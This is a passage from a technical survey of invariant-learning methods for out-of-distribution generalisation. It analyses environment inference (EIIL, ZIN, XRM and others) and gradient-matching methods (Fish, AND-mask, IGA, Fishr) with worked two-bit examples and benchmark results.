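In the main two-bit example, pooling the two environments gives a dataset where the digit is wrong 25% of the time and the colour 15%. If the reference model is the best colour rule, $0.7\,X_2$, then with squared loss $g_i$ is $-0.21$ when the colour agrees with the label and $+1.19$ when it does not. These values cancel over the whole dataset. To make the two environments' sums as large as possible in magnitude, the search has to put all the negative values in one environment and all the positive values in the other.

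| | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 85% | 15% |
| Gradient of the reference model | −0.21 | +1.19 |
| Colour disagrees with label | 0% | 100% |
| Digit disagrees with label | 25% | 25% |

This is the same ideal partition as before, but found without naming colour as the shortcut. The reference model can also give the digit some weight. The ERM rule, $0.29\,X_1 + 0.60\,X_2$, leads to the same split because it is wrong exactly when colour mispredicts the label. As long as the outputs stay between $-1$ and $1$, $g_i$ is negative for every correct prediction and positive for every wrong one.

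IRM weights the two environments equally whatever their sizes, so in the training objective the colour predicts the label correctly half the time and carries no information about it. With this split, minimising the sum of the two risks gives $0.5\,X_1$, the digit rule, even without IRM's penalty.

On less tidy data the penalty still helps. Creager and colleagues altered a set of US census records so that race and sex predicted income in training and the pattern reversed at test. EIIL scored 79.8% at test, and 69.2% without the penalty. IRM with random environments scored 17.6%. (They chose the settings for this dataset by test accuracy.)

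If the reference model uses the digit, as in the rule $0.5\,X_1$, then $g_i$ is $-0.25$ where the digit agrees with the label and $+0.75$ where it does not, so EIIL splits the data by whether the digit agrees with the label. The digit's error becomes 0% in one environment and 100% in the other, while the colour's error is 15% in both. Colour therefore looks like the stable feature, and IRM returns the colour rule, which is right only 10% of the time once the correlation between colour and label reverses.

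ERM produces such a reference model whenever the digit is the better predictor. If the digit is wrong 10% of the time and the colour 15%, ERM learns to predict from the digit and is right 90% of the time in every environment, but EIIL would replace that model with one that fails.

Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on Colored MNIST with different shares of wrong labels. Above 20%, EIIL matched or beat IRM trained on the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, it fell between ERM and IRM, and below 10% it failed while ERM did well. When they replaced the trained reference model with a hand-coded colour classifier, EIIL did well at every noise level. So the method needs a reference model that relies on the spurious feature, and researchers can't confirm that it does from the pooled data alone.

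### Results on three datasets

For the second and third datasets below, Creager and colleagues replaced IRM with group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which minimises the loss on the group where it is highest. The last column gives the result with environments or groups that people had recorded.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | With recorded environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
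| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (GroupDRO) |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (GroupDRO) |

On Colored MNIST, EIIL's lead over IRM is about as large as the variation between runs. A real lead is still plausible, because the error rate from predicting the label by colour differs by only 10 percentage points between the original environments, but by up to 100 between inferred ones.

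Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, and these form the hardest group. EIIL put most of the mismatched pictures in the same environment. It worked best with a reference model trained for only one pass through the data. Creager and colleagues suspect that the network learns the background first and the bird later, which weakens the signal EIIL uses to split the data.

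When to stop training the reference model therefore matters, and ordinary validation data can lead to the wrong choice. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, compared reference models trained for 100 and 500 steps on Waterbirds. EIIL's validation accuracy was 94.7% with the 100-step model and 95.8% with the 500-step model, but it performed worse at test with the 500-step model.

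On CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments, the improvement over ERM came from splitting the data into toxic and non-toxic comments, not from finding hidden environments. The groups in this dataset are comments that mention particular identities, such as a religion. Creager and colleagues tuned everything, including the reference model, by accuracy on the worst group in the validation data. The reference model they selected this way gave every comment the same label, so splitting the data by its errors separated the toxic comments from the non-toxic ones.

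### Two processes, one dataset

EIIL's dependence on its reference model reflects a limit on every method that sees only inputs and labels. Lin and colleagues prove this with two processes that generate two-bit data:

| | First process | Second process |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | Digit, right 75% of the time | Colour, right 85% of the time |
| Unstable feature | Colour, right 80% and 90% of the time | Digit, right 80% and 70% of the time |

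Each process has two equally large environments. After pooling, the digit is right 75% of the time and the colour 85% of the time in both processes. The full distributions also match, with both features right in 63.75% of examples, only the colour in 21.25%, only the digit in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%.

An algorithm given only the pooled data behaves the same way in both cases. Suppose the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time at test. A model that follows the digit then scores 75% under the first process and 10% under the second, while one that follows the colour scores 10% and 85%. Environment labels would help because they show which of the two error rates varies, which more data from the same pool would not do.

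Lin and colleagues built both versions from real digits. The first is the usual Colored MNIST, and they call the second MCOLOR.

| Method | Colored MNIST, test accuracy | MCOLOR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

A more general proof shows that for any data from a process with stable and spurious features, there is another process that produces the same distribution but in which at least one of those spurious features is stable.

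Environment inference can still succeed under the theorem, but its success depends on an assumption from outside the data. That assumption is sometimes right. In Lin and colleagues' satellite experiment, EIIL classified land cover in Africa with 64.8% accuracy, against 58.3% for ERM, without using any information about location. When predicting the prices of newer houses, however, EIIL had a mean squared error of 0.96, about twice ERM's.

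### Using a record of time or place

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, gets the missing information from an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as the date or location of each example. A function $\rho$ looks only at $Z$ and divides each example among $K$ environments. The method then solves

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\ldots,w_K}\ R(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho_k}(w\circ\Phi) - R_{\rho_k}(w_k\circ\Phi)\Big].$$

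$R$ is the ordinary training loss, and $R_{\rho_k}$ weights each example by its share in environment $k$. Each $w_k$ is a classifier trained for that environment alone, so the bracket measures how much a separate classifier would lower the environment's loss. Training chooses $\rho$ to make the total reduction as large as possible, and chooses features that keep this total small under any partition.

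Because $\rho$ is chosen adversarially, the two requirements for a good partition become requirements on $Z$, with $\rho(Z)$ in place of the environment $E$. The first must hold for every partition that $Z$ allows. For each spurious feature, the second must hold by at least a fixed margin under at least one partition, which can differ between features. A more detailed $Z$ makes the second requirement easier to meet and the first harder.

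Under these conditions, ZIN selects exactly the stable features if $\lambda$ lies in a suitable range and three further assumptions hold. The classifiers must be flexible enough, every feature must add some information about the label, and adding a feature must not cancel the penalty on a spurious one. The proof covers choosing among separate features, and an extension covers linear combinations of them. Lin and colleagues give no guarantee for features learned by a deep network.

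The first condition fails if $\rho$ takes the label as an input, because it can then split the data by label. Lin and colleagues say that EIIL violates the condition, because it can assign each example to any environment. EIIL still finds the digit in the two-bit example, but only because it chooses the partition against one fixed model that relies on the colour.

In an artificial test with time as $Z$, the stable feature was right 90% of the time throughout. The shortcut was right 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. In the worst test environment, ERM scored 57.3%, EIIL 16.8%, ZIN 85.4%, and IRM, when given the true halves as environments, 85.5%.

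Lin and colleagues also trained models to recognise smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, after making gender a shortcut. ZIN was not given gender but could use other annotations. Its worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as ERM's, and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with environments based on gender. One of the seven annotations was "high cheekbones". A smile lifts the cheeks, so this annotation is probably an effect of the label, and Lin and colleagues advise against using such annotations.

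Imperfect environment labels can also be used to derive new ones. *Predict then Interpolate* (2021) starts from known environments and creates new partitions in which the unstable correlations have opposite signs. On digits and product reviews with artificial shortcuts, its accuracy was 23.85 points higher than IRM's.

### What other methods assume instead

Without environment labels, a method needs another way to tell a shortcut from a stable feature. The last column of this table shows whether the researchers used group labels to choose settings or decide when to stop training in the main comparisons discussed here.

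| Approach | What stands in for environment labels | Group labels in tuning |
|---|---|---|
| EIIL | ERM has learned the shortcut | Yes on Waterbirds and CivilComments |
| KerHRM | Examples cluster by their unstable correlations | No |
| EDNIL | A few competing predictors can capture the shortcut | No |
| FEED | The network learns the shortcut first | No |
| XRM | Confident mistakes on unseen examples come from the shortcut | No |
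| UAED | Someone can specify how environments might differ | Yes on Waterbirds |

**Clustering.** Sohoni and colleagues introduced GEORGE in 2020. It clusters a reference model's outputs within each class and treats the clusters as groups. In Creager and colleagues' test on Colored MNIST, it scored 12.8%, slightly below ERM. They suggest this is because GEORGE assumes that all examples in a group share a label, which rules out the partition Colored MNIST needs.

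KerHRM instead assumes that each environment has its own function from unstable features to labels, and it sorts examples by the function that fits them. Huang and colleagues tested it on Colored MNIST with 20% label noise. Its accuracy averaged 58.0% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points, and 66.1% over the best five. They trained it on 5,000 images instead of 50,000 because it required so much computation.

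**Jointly learned partitions.** Huang and colleagues' own method, EDNIL, replaces the clusters with one network that has a separate output head $f^e$ for each environment. Examples go to the head that predicts them best:

$$P(e \mid x, y) = \frac{\exp\big(-\ell(f^e(x), y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{e'} \exp\big(-\ell(f^{e'}(x), y)/\tau\big)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharp the choice is. Training makes the heads more distinct, while a second network learns from the current partition with IRM.

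On two-bit data, one head could learn to follow the colour and the other to predict its opposite. Every example would then fit one of the heads perfectly. The same is true if one head follows the digit and the other predicts its opposite, or if one always predicts $+1$ and the other always $-1$. EDNIL has a loss term that rules out the last solution by keeping the environments independent of the label. Another term keeps the IRM network's loss similar across environments, but this favours whichever feature that network already relies on. Whether the heads split on colour or digit must therefore depend on how training starts and which feature is easier to learn.

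Both terms improved EDNIL's score on a version of the altered census data. Under the reversed pattern, EDNIL scored 77.5% with both terms, 72.5% without the term that uses the IRM network, and 41.3% without the term for label independence, about the same as ERM.

| Worst-case test accuracy | ERM | EIIL | EDNIL | IRM with ideal environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 20% label noise | 21.7% | 63.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
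| Waterbirds | 72.8% | 68.6% | 78.6% | 83.2% |
| Sentence pairs with a misleading hypothesis | 52.6% | 51.7% | 54.5% | 56.9% |

Huang and colleagues tuned these models on validation data with the same distribution as the training data. For Waterbirds, they merged the original training and validation sets and split them again, which left about 170 waterbirds on land for training instead of 56. Their Waterbirds scores are therefore not comparable with those of Creager and colleagues.

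**Deliberately biased references.** Since EIIL needs a reference model that relies on the shortcut, another option is to train one on purpose. FEED does so with the loss

$$\ell_q(p) = \frac{1 - p^q}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Compared with cross-entropy, the gradient has an extra factor of $p^q$. For $q = 0.7$, this factor is 0.93 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.20 at $p = 0.1$, so training concentrates on examples that the model already gets right. Early on, these are mostly the ones that fit an easy shortcut. FEED begins with two random halves and trains the reference on one of them. After each pass, it moves the examples that fit the reference into that half and the others out.

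On Colored MNIST, FEED separated the examples exactly by whether the colour agreed with the label. It did the same with only 10% label noise, where the digit is the better predictor and EIIL fails. On Waterbirds, the second environment contained 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land and 195 waterbirds on water.

The same loss can also lead to the opposite mistake. Creager and colleagues tested learning from failure (LfF), which uses this loss to train a biased model and gives extra weight to the examples that model gets wrong when training a second model. On Colored MNIST, LfF scored 15.0% in training and 90.0% at test, although a model that uses only the digit can expect at most 75%. LfF had learned to predict the opposite of the label that the colour indicated in training. As $q$ approached zero, test accuracy was 30.6%.

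If a large network memorises the exceptions to a shortcut, its training errors no longer reveal them. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by training twin networks on random halves of the data and looking at each twin's errors on the half it has not seen.

They also change labels during training. If the twin that was not trained on an example predicts a class with probability $p$, the example's label switches to that class with probability $(np - 1)/(n - 1)$, where $n$ is the number of classes. With two classes this is $2p - 1$. In the pooled two-bit data, a twin that follows the colour would predict the colour's class with probability 0.85, so 70% of the labels that disagree with the colour would switch in the first round. The error from predicting by colour would fall from 15% to 4.5%, which would make both twins even more likely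 to rely on it.

After training, the examples that either twin gets wrong under the original labels form one environment, and the rest form the other. XRM selects its settings by the number of changed labels, so it needs no group labels. Its weakness is that a confident mistake can have other causes, such as a wrong label.

Pezeshki and colleagues ran GroupDRO on seven datasets with three kinds of groups. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 61.6% with class labels as groups, 70.1% with human annotations and 78.1% with the environments XRM found without those annotations. XRM's lead over human annotations comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where GroupDRO scored 10.1% with the original environments and 69.7% with XRM's. On the other six datasets, XRM's environments averaged 79.5%, close to the 80.1% with human annotations and above the 70.3% with class labels.

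Another test used five image collections already divided by source, with a different training method that matches the spread of features across environments. Average accuracy was 61.1% for ERM, 64.2% with the recorded sources as environments and 62.8% with XRM's environments, so XRM achieved roughly half the gain that the recorded sources gave.

They also tested the limits of XRM on four versions of Colored MNIST. When two rows have the same two percentages, their pooled training data has the same distribution.

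| Stable feature | Digit right in training | Colour right in training | ERM, test accuracy | XRM with GroupDRO, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% |
| Digit | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% |

XRM helped whenever the digit was the stable feature, even when the digit was also the better predictor, and hurt whenever the colour was stable. It therefore relies on the assumption that the easiest feature to learn is spurious, and Pezeshki and colleagues recommend it only where that seems likely.

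*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (UAED; Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) creates environments by transforming the data instead of dividing it. The user specifies a family of transformations, and the method learns how often to apply each one while it trains the model.

The choice of transformation family supplies much of the missing information. On Colored MNIST, the transformation changes how often the colour disagrees with the label, so the user must already suspect that colour is spurious. UAED with the IRM penalty scored 72.3%, compared with 66.8% for IRM in the original environments and 72.2% for IRM in environments with hand-picked colour-label disagreement rates of 20% and 80%. On rotated digits, UAED scored 94.2% and IRM 65.8%, but IRM trained on two angles, while UAED could use all five, including the test angles.

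On Waterbirds, the GroupDRO version of UAED had a worst-group accuracy of 87.8%, against 86.0% for ordinary GroupDRO. With a smaller network, both scored 78.0%. Matymov and colleagues say the method works without predefined groups, but they used worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training, and calculating that accuracy requires group labels.

UAED's objective is also puzzling because, as written, it chooses transformations that make the penalty small, whereas EIIL and ZIN choose environments that make it large. The main safeguard is a term that discourages moving far from an initial distribution over transformations. Without that term, accuracy on Colored MNIST fell to 67.5%.

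### How much the validation labels are worth

Pezeshki and colleagues collected results for several methods with and without group labels in the validation data. None of the methods below had group labels for training. Just train twice (JTT) trains a model, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, with labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with labels | CelebA, without |
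|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 78.0% | 75.0% | 77.2% | 53.0% |
| EIIL | 78.7% | 64.5% | 77.8% | 41.7% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 71.2% | 81.1% | 48.3% |
| XRM with GroupDRO | – | 88.1% | – | 89.1% |

Without validation labels, EIIL did worse than ERM on both datasets (66.4% on Waterbirds and 54.3% on CelebA). Much of its apparent success at finding hidden groups therefore came from human labels for those groups in the validation set. XRM and BAM do not need these labels, and averaged 80.4% and 79.8% respectively over four datasets.

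Environment inference may be unnecessary when a small set of examples has group labels. Pezeshki and colleagues cite Izmailov and colleagues (2022), who found that retraining only the last layer of a network on such a set is enough to reach state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy.

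## How does gradient matching favour stable features?

IRM tests whether one classifier is the best possible in every environment, whereas gradient matching compares the gradients from each environment at each training step. Each gradient gives a direction in which to change the parameters. A change that lowers the loss in every environment probably uses a feature that the environments share, while a change that lowers it in only one may rely on a shortcut specific to that environment.

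Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, built a training objective on this idea. Let $G_e$ be the gradient of the average loss in environment $e$. A small step of size $\alpha$ against $G_1$ changes the loss in the second environment by about $-\alpha\,G_1 \cdot G_2$. If this inner product is positive, the step helps in both environments. If it is negative, progress in one comes at the other's expense. For $S$ environments, the objective subtracts the average inner product from the average loss:

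$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{S}\sum_e R^e(\theta) \;-\; \gamma\,\frac{2}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i<j} G_i \cdot G_j$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets how much the inner products count.

Fifty environments form 1,225 pairs, but nobody has to compute 1,225 products, because

$$2\sum_{i<j} G_i\cdot G_j = \Big\|\sum_i G_i\Big\|^2 - \sum_i \|G_i\|^2.$$

Computing the right-hand side takes one squared length per environment and one for the sum, so the work grows linearly with the number of environments.

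Training on the objective is the expensive part. Gradient descent needs the slope of the inner product, which is

$$\nabla(G_1 \cdot G_2) = H_1G_2 + H_2G_1,$$

where $H_e$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in environment $e$. It describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. A large network has far too many parameters to store this matrix. Software can compute the products without storing it, but has to differentiate through the gradient calculation at every step.

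### How Fish avoids second derivatives

Fish, the algorithm that Shi and colleagues propose, uses only ordinary gradients. It makes a copy of the model, trains the copy on one batch from each environment in turn, and then moves the original part of the way towards the copy:

```
for step = 1, 2, ..., T:
    copy = theta
    for each environment e, in a new random order:
        draw a batch from e
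        g = gradient of the loss on that batch, at copy
        copy = copy - alpha * g
    theta = theta + epsilon * (copy - theta)
```

Nothing in this code mentions an inner product. It arises because the second gradient comes from a slightly different place than the first. Take two environments, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the batch gradients at the starting point $\theta$. After the first step, the copy is at $\theta - \alpha g_1$. A Taylor expansion gives the second gradient there:

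$$\tilde g_2 = g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1 + O(\alpha^2)$$

The total movement over both steps is therefore

$$\theta - \tilde\theta = \alpha(g_1 + g_2) - \alpha^2 H_2 g_1 + O(\alpha^3).$$

Half the time the environments come in the other order, and the middle term is $H_1g_2$ instead. The average of $H_2g_1$ and $H_1g_2$ is half the slope of the inner product, so on average over orders and batches

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta - \tilde\theta] = \alpha(G_1 + G_2) - \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\nabla(G_1\cdot G_2) + O(\alpha^3).$$

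The first term is an ordinary ERM step. The second moves the parameters towards a larger inner product. (One line of the proof by Shi and colleagues has a plus sign here, but the lines around it have the correct minus.)

Their theorem holds for any number of environments. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the direction of Fish's average update minus its ERM part approaches the direction that increases the average inner product fastest. The theorem covers only the direction of this remainder, not its size. The ERM part shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$ and the remainder in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so the approximation is most accurate when the inner product has the least influence on the update. With two environments, the expansion above matches a gradient step on the original objective with $\gamma = \alpha/4$, which is 0.00025 at a step size of 0.001.

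Users of Fish therefore can't set $\gamma$ directly. Shi and colleagues derived a variant, SmoothFish, that restores this control, but they found that changing $\gamma$ made little difference to their results. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a large inner product corresponds to reliance on stable features, because that depends on the data.

In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, Fish trained about ten times as fast as direct optimisation, but it is still slower than ERM. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) point out in *Fishr* that the inner steps have to run one after another, which multiplies training time by the number of environments. For datasets with many environments, Shi and colleagues sampled five or ten at random in each round.

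The same expansion had appeared in meta-learning, which trains models to adapt quickly to new tasks. Fish is a modified version of Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm whose inner steps all use the same task. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) extends the matching to classes. It splits both the environments and the classes into two parts, which gives four tasks, and matches the gradients of two of them at each step.

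### Shortcuts that appear in only one environment

Shi and colleagues first tested the objective on a linear model with four features, each on or off. In half the examples, all the features are off and the label is 0. In another 40%, the label is 1 and two features are on, the first and one that differs between environments. In the remaining 10%, only the first feature is on, and 30% of these examples have the label 1.

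The first feature predicts the label with 93% accuracy in every environment. The local feature has 97% accuracy in its own environment and at most 57% elsewhere. ERM scored 97% on the two training environments and 57% on the test environment, where the fourth feature was the local one. Fish and direct optimisation of the inner-product objective both scored 93% on the training and test environments.

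Gradient matching seems to favour the stable feature because, at the start of training, only that feature has a nonzero gradient in both environments. With a logistic loss and all weights at zero, the gradient in the first environment is $-0.18$ for the stable feature and $-0.20$ for the local one. In the second environment, the stable feature's gradient is again $-0.18$, but the first environment's local feature is always off, so its gradient is zero. The stable feature therefore adds $0.18^2$, or about 0.032, to the inner product of the two environments' gradients, while the local features add nothing, however well they predict.

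The printed weights are harder to interpret than the accuracies. An example with only the first feature on gets a score of about 0.1 from ERM and about 0 from gradient matching, but the reported accuracies require ERM to label it 0 and gradient matching to label it 1. Rounding may explain the mismatch. Gradient matching also shrank all the weights, from 2.8 to 0.4 for the stable feature and from 3.3 to 0.2 for the two local ones.

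The second test used small pictures of squares and ovals. Each training environment had its own two colours, one for squares and one for ovals, so colour predicted shape perfectly within an environment. In the test data, each shape's colour was drawn at random from all the training colours. Shi and colleagues varied the number of environments from 5 to 50 and averaged the results over five runs.

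Every method reached 100% accuracy in training. On test data, direct optimisation and Fish scored above 90% with ten or more environments and close to 100% with 20 or more. ERM stayed near the 50% expected from guessing until there were about 20 environments, and reached 95% only with 40 or more. Learning the shape presumably becomes easier as the number of colours to memorise grows.

IRM's constraint does not address this problem. A table listing which shape goes with each colour makes no errors in any training environment, so it is an invariant predictor. Gradients can still distinguish colour from shape. Suppose a network represents only colour and has separate weights for each colour. A batch from one environment then changes weights that a batch from another does not, so the inner product of their gradients is zero. If the network represents only shape, batches from every environment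 change the same weights, and their gradients point in the same direction.

Two controls show that the environments themselves matter. In the first, Shi and colleagues ran Fish on random groups instead of environments. With ten environments, accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, the same as ERM. Random groups all have the same expected gradient, $\bar G$, so the expected inner product is $\|\bar G\|^2$, which contains no information about differences between environments. The second control was Reptile, which takes its inner steps within one environment and scored 50% at test for any number of environments.

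The grouping had much less effect on four more realistic datasets, where results with correct environments ranged from 0.1 points worse to 2.1 points better than with random ones.

### Shortcuts that keep their sign

In these artificial tests, a shortcut from one environment is absent from the others. In the two-bit example, colour is present in both environments and points to the same label, but it agrees with that label 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. The digit agrees with the label 75% of the time.

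For a linear model with weights of zero on the digit and the colour, the gradients are

$$G_1 = -(0.5,\ 0.8), \qquad G_2 = -(0.5,\ 0.6).$$

The digit adds $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ to the inner product, and the colour adds $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. By this measure, the unstable colour feature looks almost twice as well aligned as the stable digit feature. The angle between the two gradients is only about 8 degrees.

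Fish gives the digit no advantage here either. With $\alpha = 0.1$, two ordinary steps from the starting point would add 0.100 to the digit's weight and 0.140 to the colour's. Fish adds 0.0926 and 0.1313 on average over the two orders, so it slows the digit slightly more than the colour, by 7.4% against 6.3%. Both slow down because the first step already corrects part of the error, leaving less for the second step to correct. In this model, the inner-product term slows progress that the environments share.

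More generally, the inner product depends on how long the gradients are as well as on their directions, and gradients are long where the model is bad. If the two-bit model uses only the digit, with weight $w$, both gradients equal $w - 0.5$ and the objective becomes

$$\left(\tfrac12 - \gamma\right)(w - 0.5)^2 + 0.375.$$

For $\gamma$ below one half, the best weight is 0.5, the same as without the extra term. Above one half, the objective falls without limit as $w$ moves away from 0.5 in either direction. With both inputs, the threshold for $\gamma$ is about 0.37. Even at $\gamma = 0.35$, just below this threshold, the best weights are 0.31 and 0.61, hardly different from ERM's 0.29 and 0.60.

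Shi and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. To keep the gradients from exploding during direct optimisation, they divided each inner product by the lengths of the two gradients. This gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and $-1$ when they are opposite. The table shows the inner product and the cosine for four two-bit rules.

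| Rule | Average training loss | Gradients in the two environments | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\,X_1$ (digit) | 0.375 | (0, −0.60) and (0, −0.45) | 0.270 | 1.00 |
| $0.7\,X_2$ (colour) | 0.255 | (−0.22, −0.10) and (−0.29, +0.10) | 0.054 | 0.73 |
| $0.29\,X_1 + 0.60\,X_2$ (ERM) | 0.218 | (+0.03, −0.09) and (−0.03, +0.09) | −0.008 | −1.00 |
| 0 (constant) | 0.500 | (−0.50, −0.80) and (−0.50, −0.60) | 0.730 | 0.99 |

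The raw inner product of the gradients is highest for the constant predictor, which ignores the input. Their cosine looks more promising because it is 1, the maximum, for the digit rule and $-1$ at any ERM solution with two environments, unless both gradients are zero. The average gradient is zero at an ERM solution, so the two gradients must cancel.

But the digit rule is not the only rule with a cosine of 1. For $0.4\,X_1 + 0.4\,X_2$, the gradients are $(0.06, -0.24)$ and $(0.02, -0.08)$. The first is three times the second, so the cosine is also 1. The average loss is only 0.236, so no value of $\gamma$ makes the digit rule preferable. As $\gamma$ grows, the best rule approaches $0.35\,X_1 + 0.49\,X_2$, which is the optimum for the second environment alone and follows the colour whenever the inputs disagree.

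A third environment would help if the colour's correlation with the label reversed there, for example to 10% agreement. The colour's gradient at the start would be $+0.8$ in that environment, and its average contribution over the three pairs would fall from 0.48 to about $-0.21$, while the digit's would stay at 0.25. Gradient direction is thus a good signal for shortcuts that vanish or reverse between training environments, but a poor one for shortcuts that only get weaker.

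This calculation uses a linear model with fixed inputs, whereas a network could drop colour from its representation altogether. Little published evidence suggests that this happens. On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, Fish scored 51.6% and ERM 52.0%.

### Signs, means and variances

Other methods compare the gradients in different ways, and some of them handle the two-bit example better.

In *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) use only the signs of the gradients. They compare learning from pooled data to studying two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with red arrows showing the moves and the other with handwritten solutions. A student could solve every puzzle by following the arrows in one book and the handwriting in the other, without learning chess. Averaging gradients allows this kind of solution because a change that helps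 with only one book still contributes to the average.

Their remedy, the AND-mask, updates a parameter only if its gradient has the same sign in every environment, though a threshold can relax this rule. Parascandolo and colleagues proved that when the gradients are pure noise, the expected squared length of the masked gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of environments, while that of the plain average shrinks only in inverse proportion to that number. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the mask kept the network from memorising random labels.

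In the two-bit example, the environments' gradients initially have the same sign for each weight, so training proceeds as in ERM. With small steps from zero, it stops at about $0.30\,X_1 + 0.51\,X_2$, where the gradients have opposite signs for both weights and the mask blocks every update. By then, the model has learned to follow the colour. Ramé and colleagues describe points where training gets stuck in this way as dead zones. *SAND-mask* (2021) replaces the strict test with a smooth weight that also depends on how similar the gradients are in size, which should reduce the chance of getting stuck.

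Inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA) compares the mean gradients themselves, including their size. It comes from Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* They treat one gradient step on an environment's data as a way of adapting the model to that environment. If the step is the same for every environment, knowing the environment does not change the model. IGA therefore penalises the variance of the gradients across environments. With two environments, the penalty is

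$$\tfrac14\|G_1 - G_2\|^2 = \|\bar G\|^2 - G_1 \cdot G_2.$$

The only addition to Shi and colleagues' objective is the squared length of the average gradient, which removes the reward for long gradients.

On two-bit data this makes a large difference. With weights $w_1$ on the digit and $w_2$ on the colour, the penalty works out as

$$0.0025\left[(w_1 - 2)^2 + w_2^2\right].$$

The penalty pulls the colour's weight towards zero, as it should. At a penalty weight of 20, the colour and the digit have equal weights, and above that every prediction follows the digit. But the penalty also pulls the digit's weight towards 2, four times its correct value, so a very large penalty weight gives the right classifications with far too much confidence.

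The digit rule itself, $0.5\,X_1$, has unequal gradients for the colour's weight, $-0.60$ and $-0.45$, because adding colour would help more in the first environment. Zhang and colleagues proved in their causal framework that an invariant model has equal gradients in all environments if the stable factors have the same distribution everywhere and every model with slightly different parameters is also invariant. A linear model with colour among its inputs, such as this one, fails the second condition because a small change in one weight makes it use colour. A network that has discarded colour early on might meet it. The proof doesn't show that equal gradients imply invariance, though Zhang and colleagues say that matching gradients encourages invariance.

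Shi and colleagues object to IGA for a different reason. If a single model is optimal in every training environment, its gradients are all zero and so is their variance, so IGA returns the same model as ERM. This happens in their four-feature example, where a model can use both local features and be optimal in both environments. Training on their own objective can still move away from that model, because the objective rewards gradients that are aligned but not zero. The same property makes the unnormalised version diverge.

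Koyama and Yamaguchi also ask when an invariant predictor has the lowest OOD risk. For a dog photographed on grass, they answer that the possible environments must include one that removes the clues in the background but leaves the dog's appearance unchanged, such as a photo studio with a green screen. If every animal appears only in its natural habitat, a model that ignores the background is not optimal.

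Fishr, the method of Ramé and colleagues, looks at how much gradients differ within an environment. Every example has its own gradient, and $v_e$ lists the variance of these gradients in environment $e$, with one entry per parameter. The penalty is

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_e \|v_e - \bar v\|^2,$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the $v_e$. Two environments can have the same average gradient while their examples disagree to very different degrees, and Fishr picks up that difference.

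Fishr also tends to equalise the risks. In the two-bit example, every squared input is 1, so the mean squared gradient for each weight equals the mean squared error. Matching these mean squares would be the same as REx, which penalises differences in risk. Fishr subtracts the squared average gradient first, so the digit rule gets a small penalty of 0.006, compared with 0.021 for the ERM rule. The digit rule has a better objective than the ERM rule when the penalty weight exceeds about 11.

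Ramé and colleagues tested Fishr on the original Colored MNIST task, using settings that others had tuned for IRM, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% |
| REx | 71.7% | 67.2% |
| Fishr, classifier only | 71.0% | 69.5% |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6% | 71.2% |
| Fishr, feature extractor only | 65.6% | 73.8% |

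The last row has the highest test accuracy but is probably not the best result. A model that ignored colour would score about the same in training and at test. The model in the last row scored eight points higher at test, where the colours are reversed, so it probably learned to use colour slightly in reverse. The version that uses all the weights comes much closer to ignoring colour.

IRMv1 uses less of the gradient than any of these methods. For a linear model, its penalty depends only on the component of the gradient along the current weights. The digit rule has zero penalty because its remaining gradients, $(0, -0.60)$ and $(0, -0.45)$, are perpendicular to its weights, $(0.5, 0)$. The table compares the methods on the main two-bit example, using a linear model and squared loss.

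| Method | What it compares across environments | Result on two-bit data |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, normalised | Direction of the mean gradients | Approaches $0.35\,X_1 + 0.49\,X_2$ as $\gamma$ grows |
| AND-mask | Sign of each entry | Stops near $0.30\,X_1 + 0.51\,X_2$ when training starts from zero |
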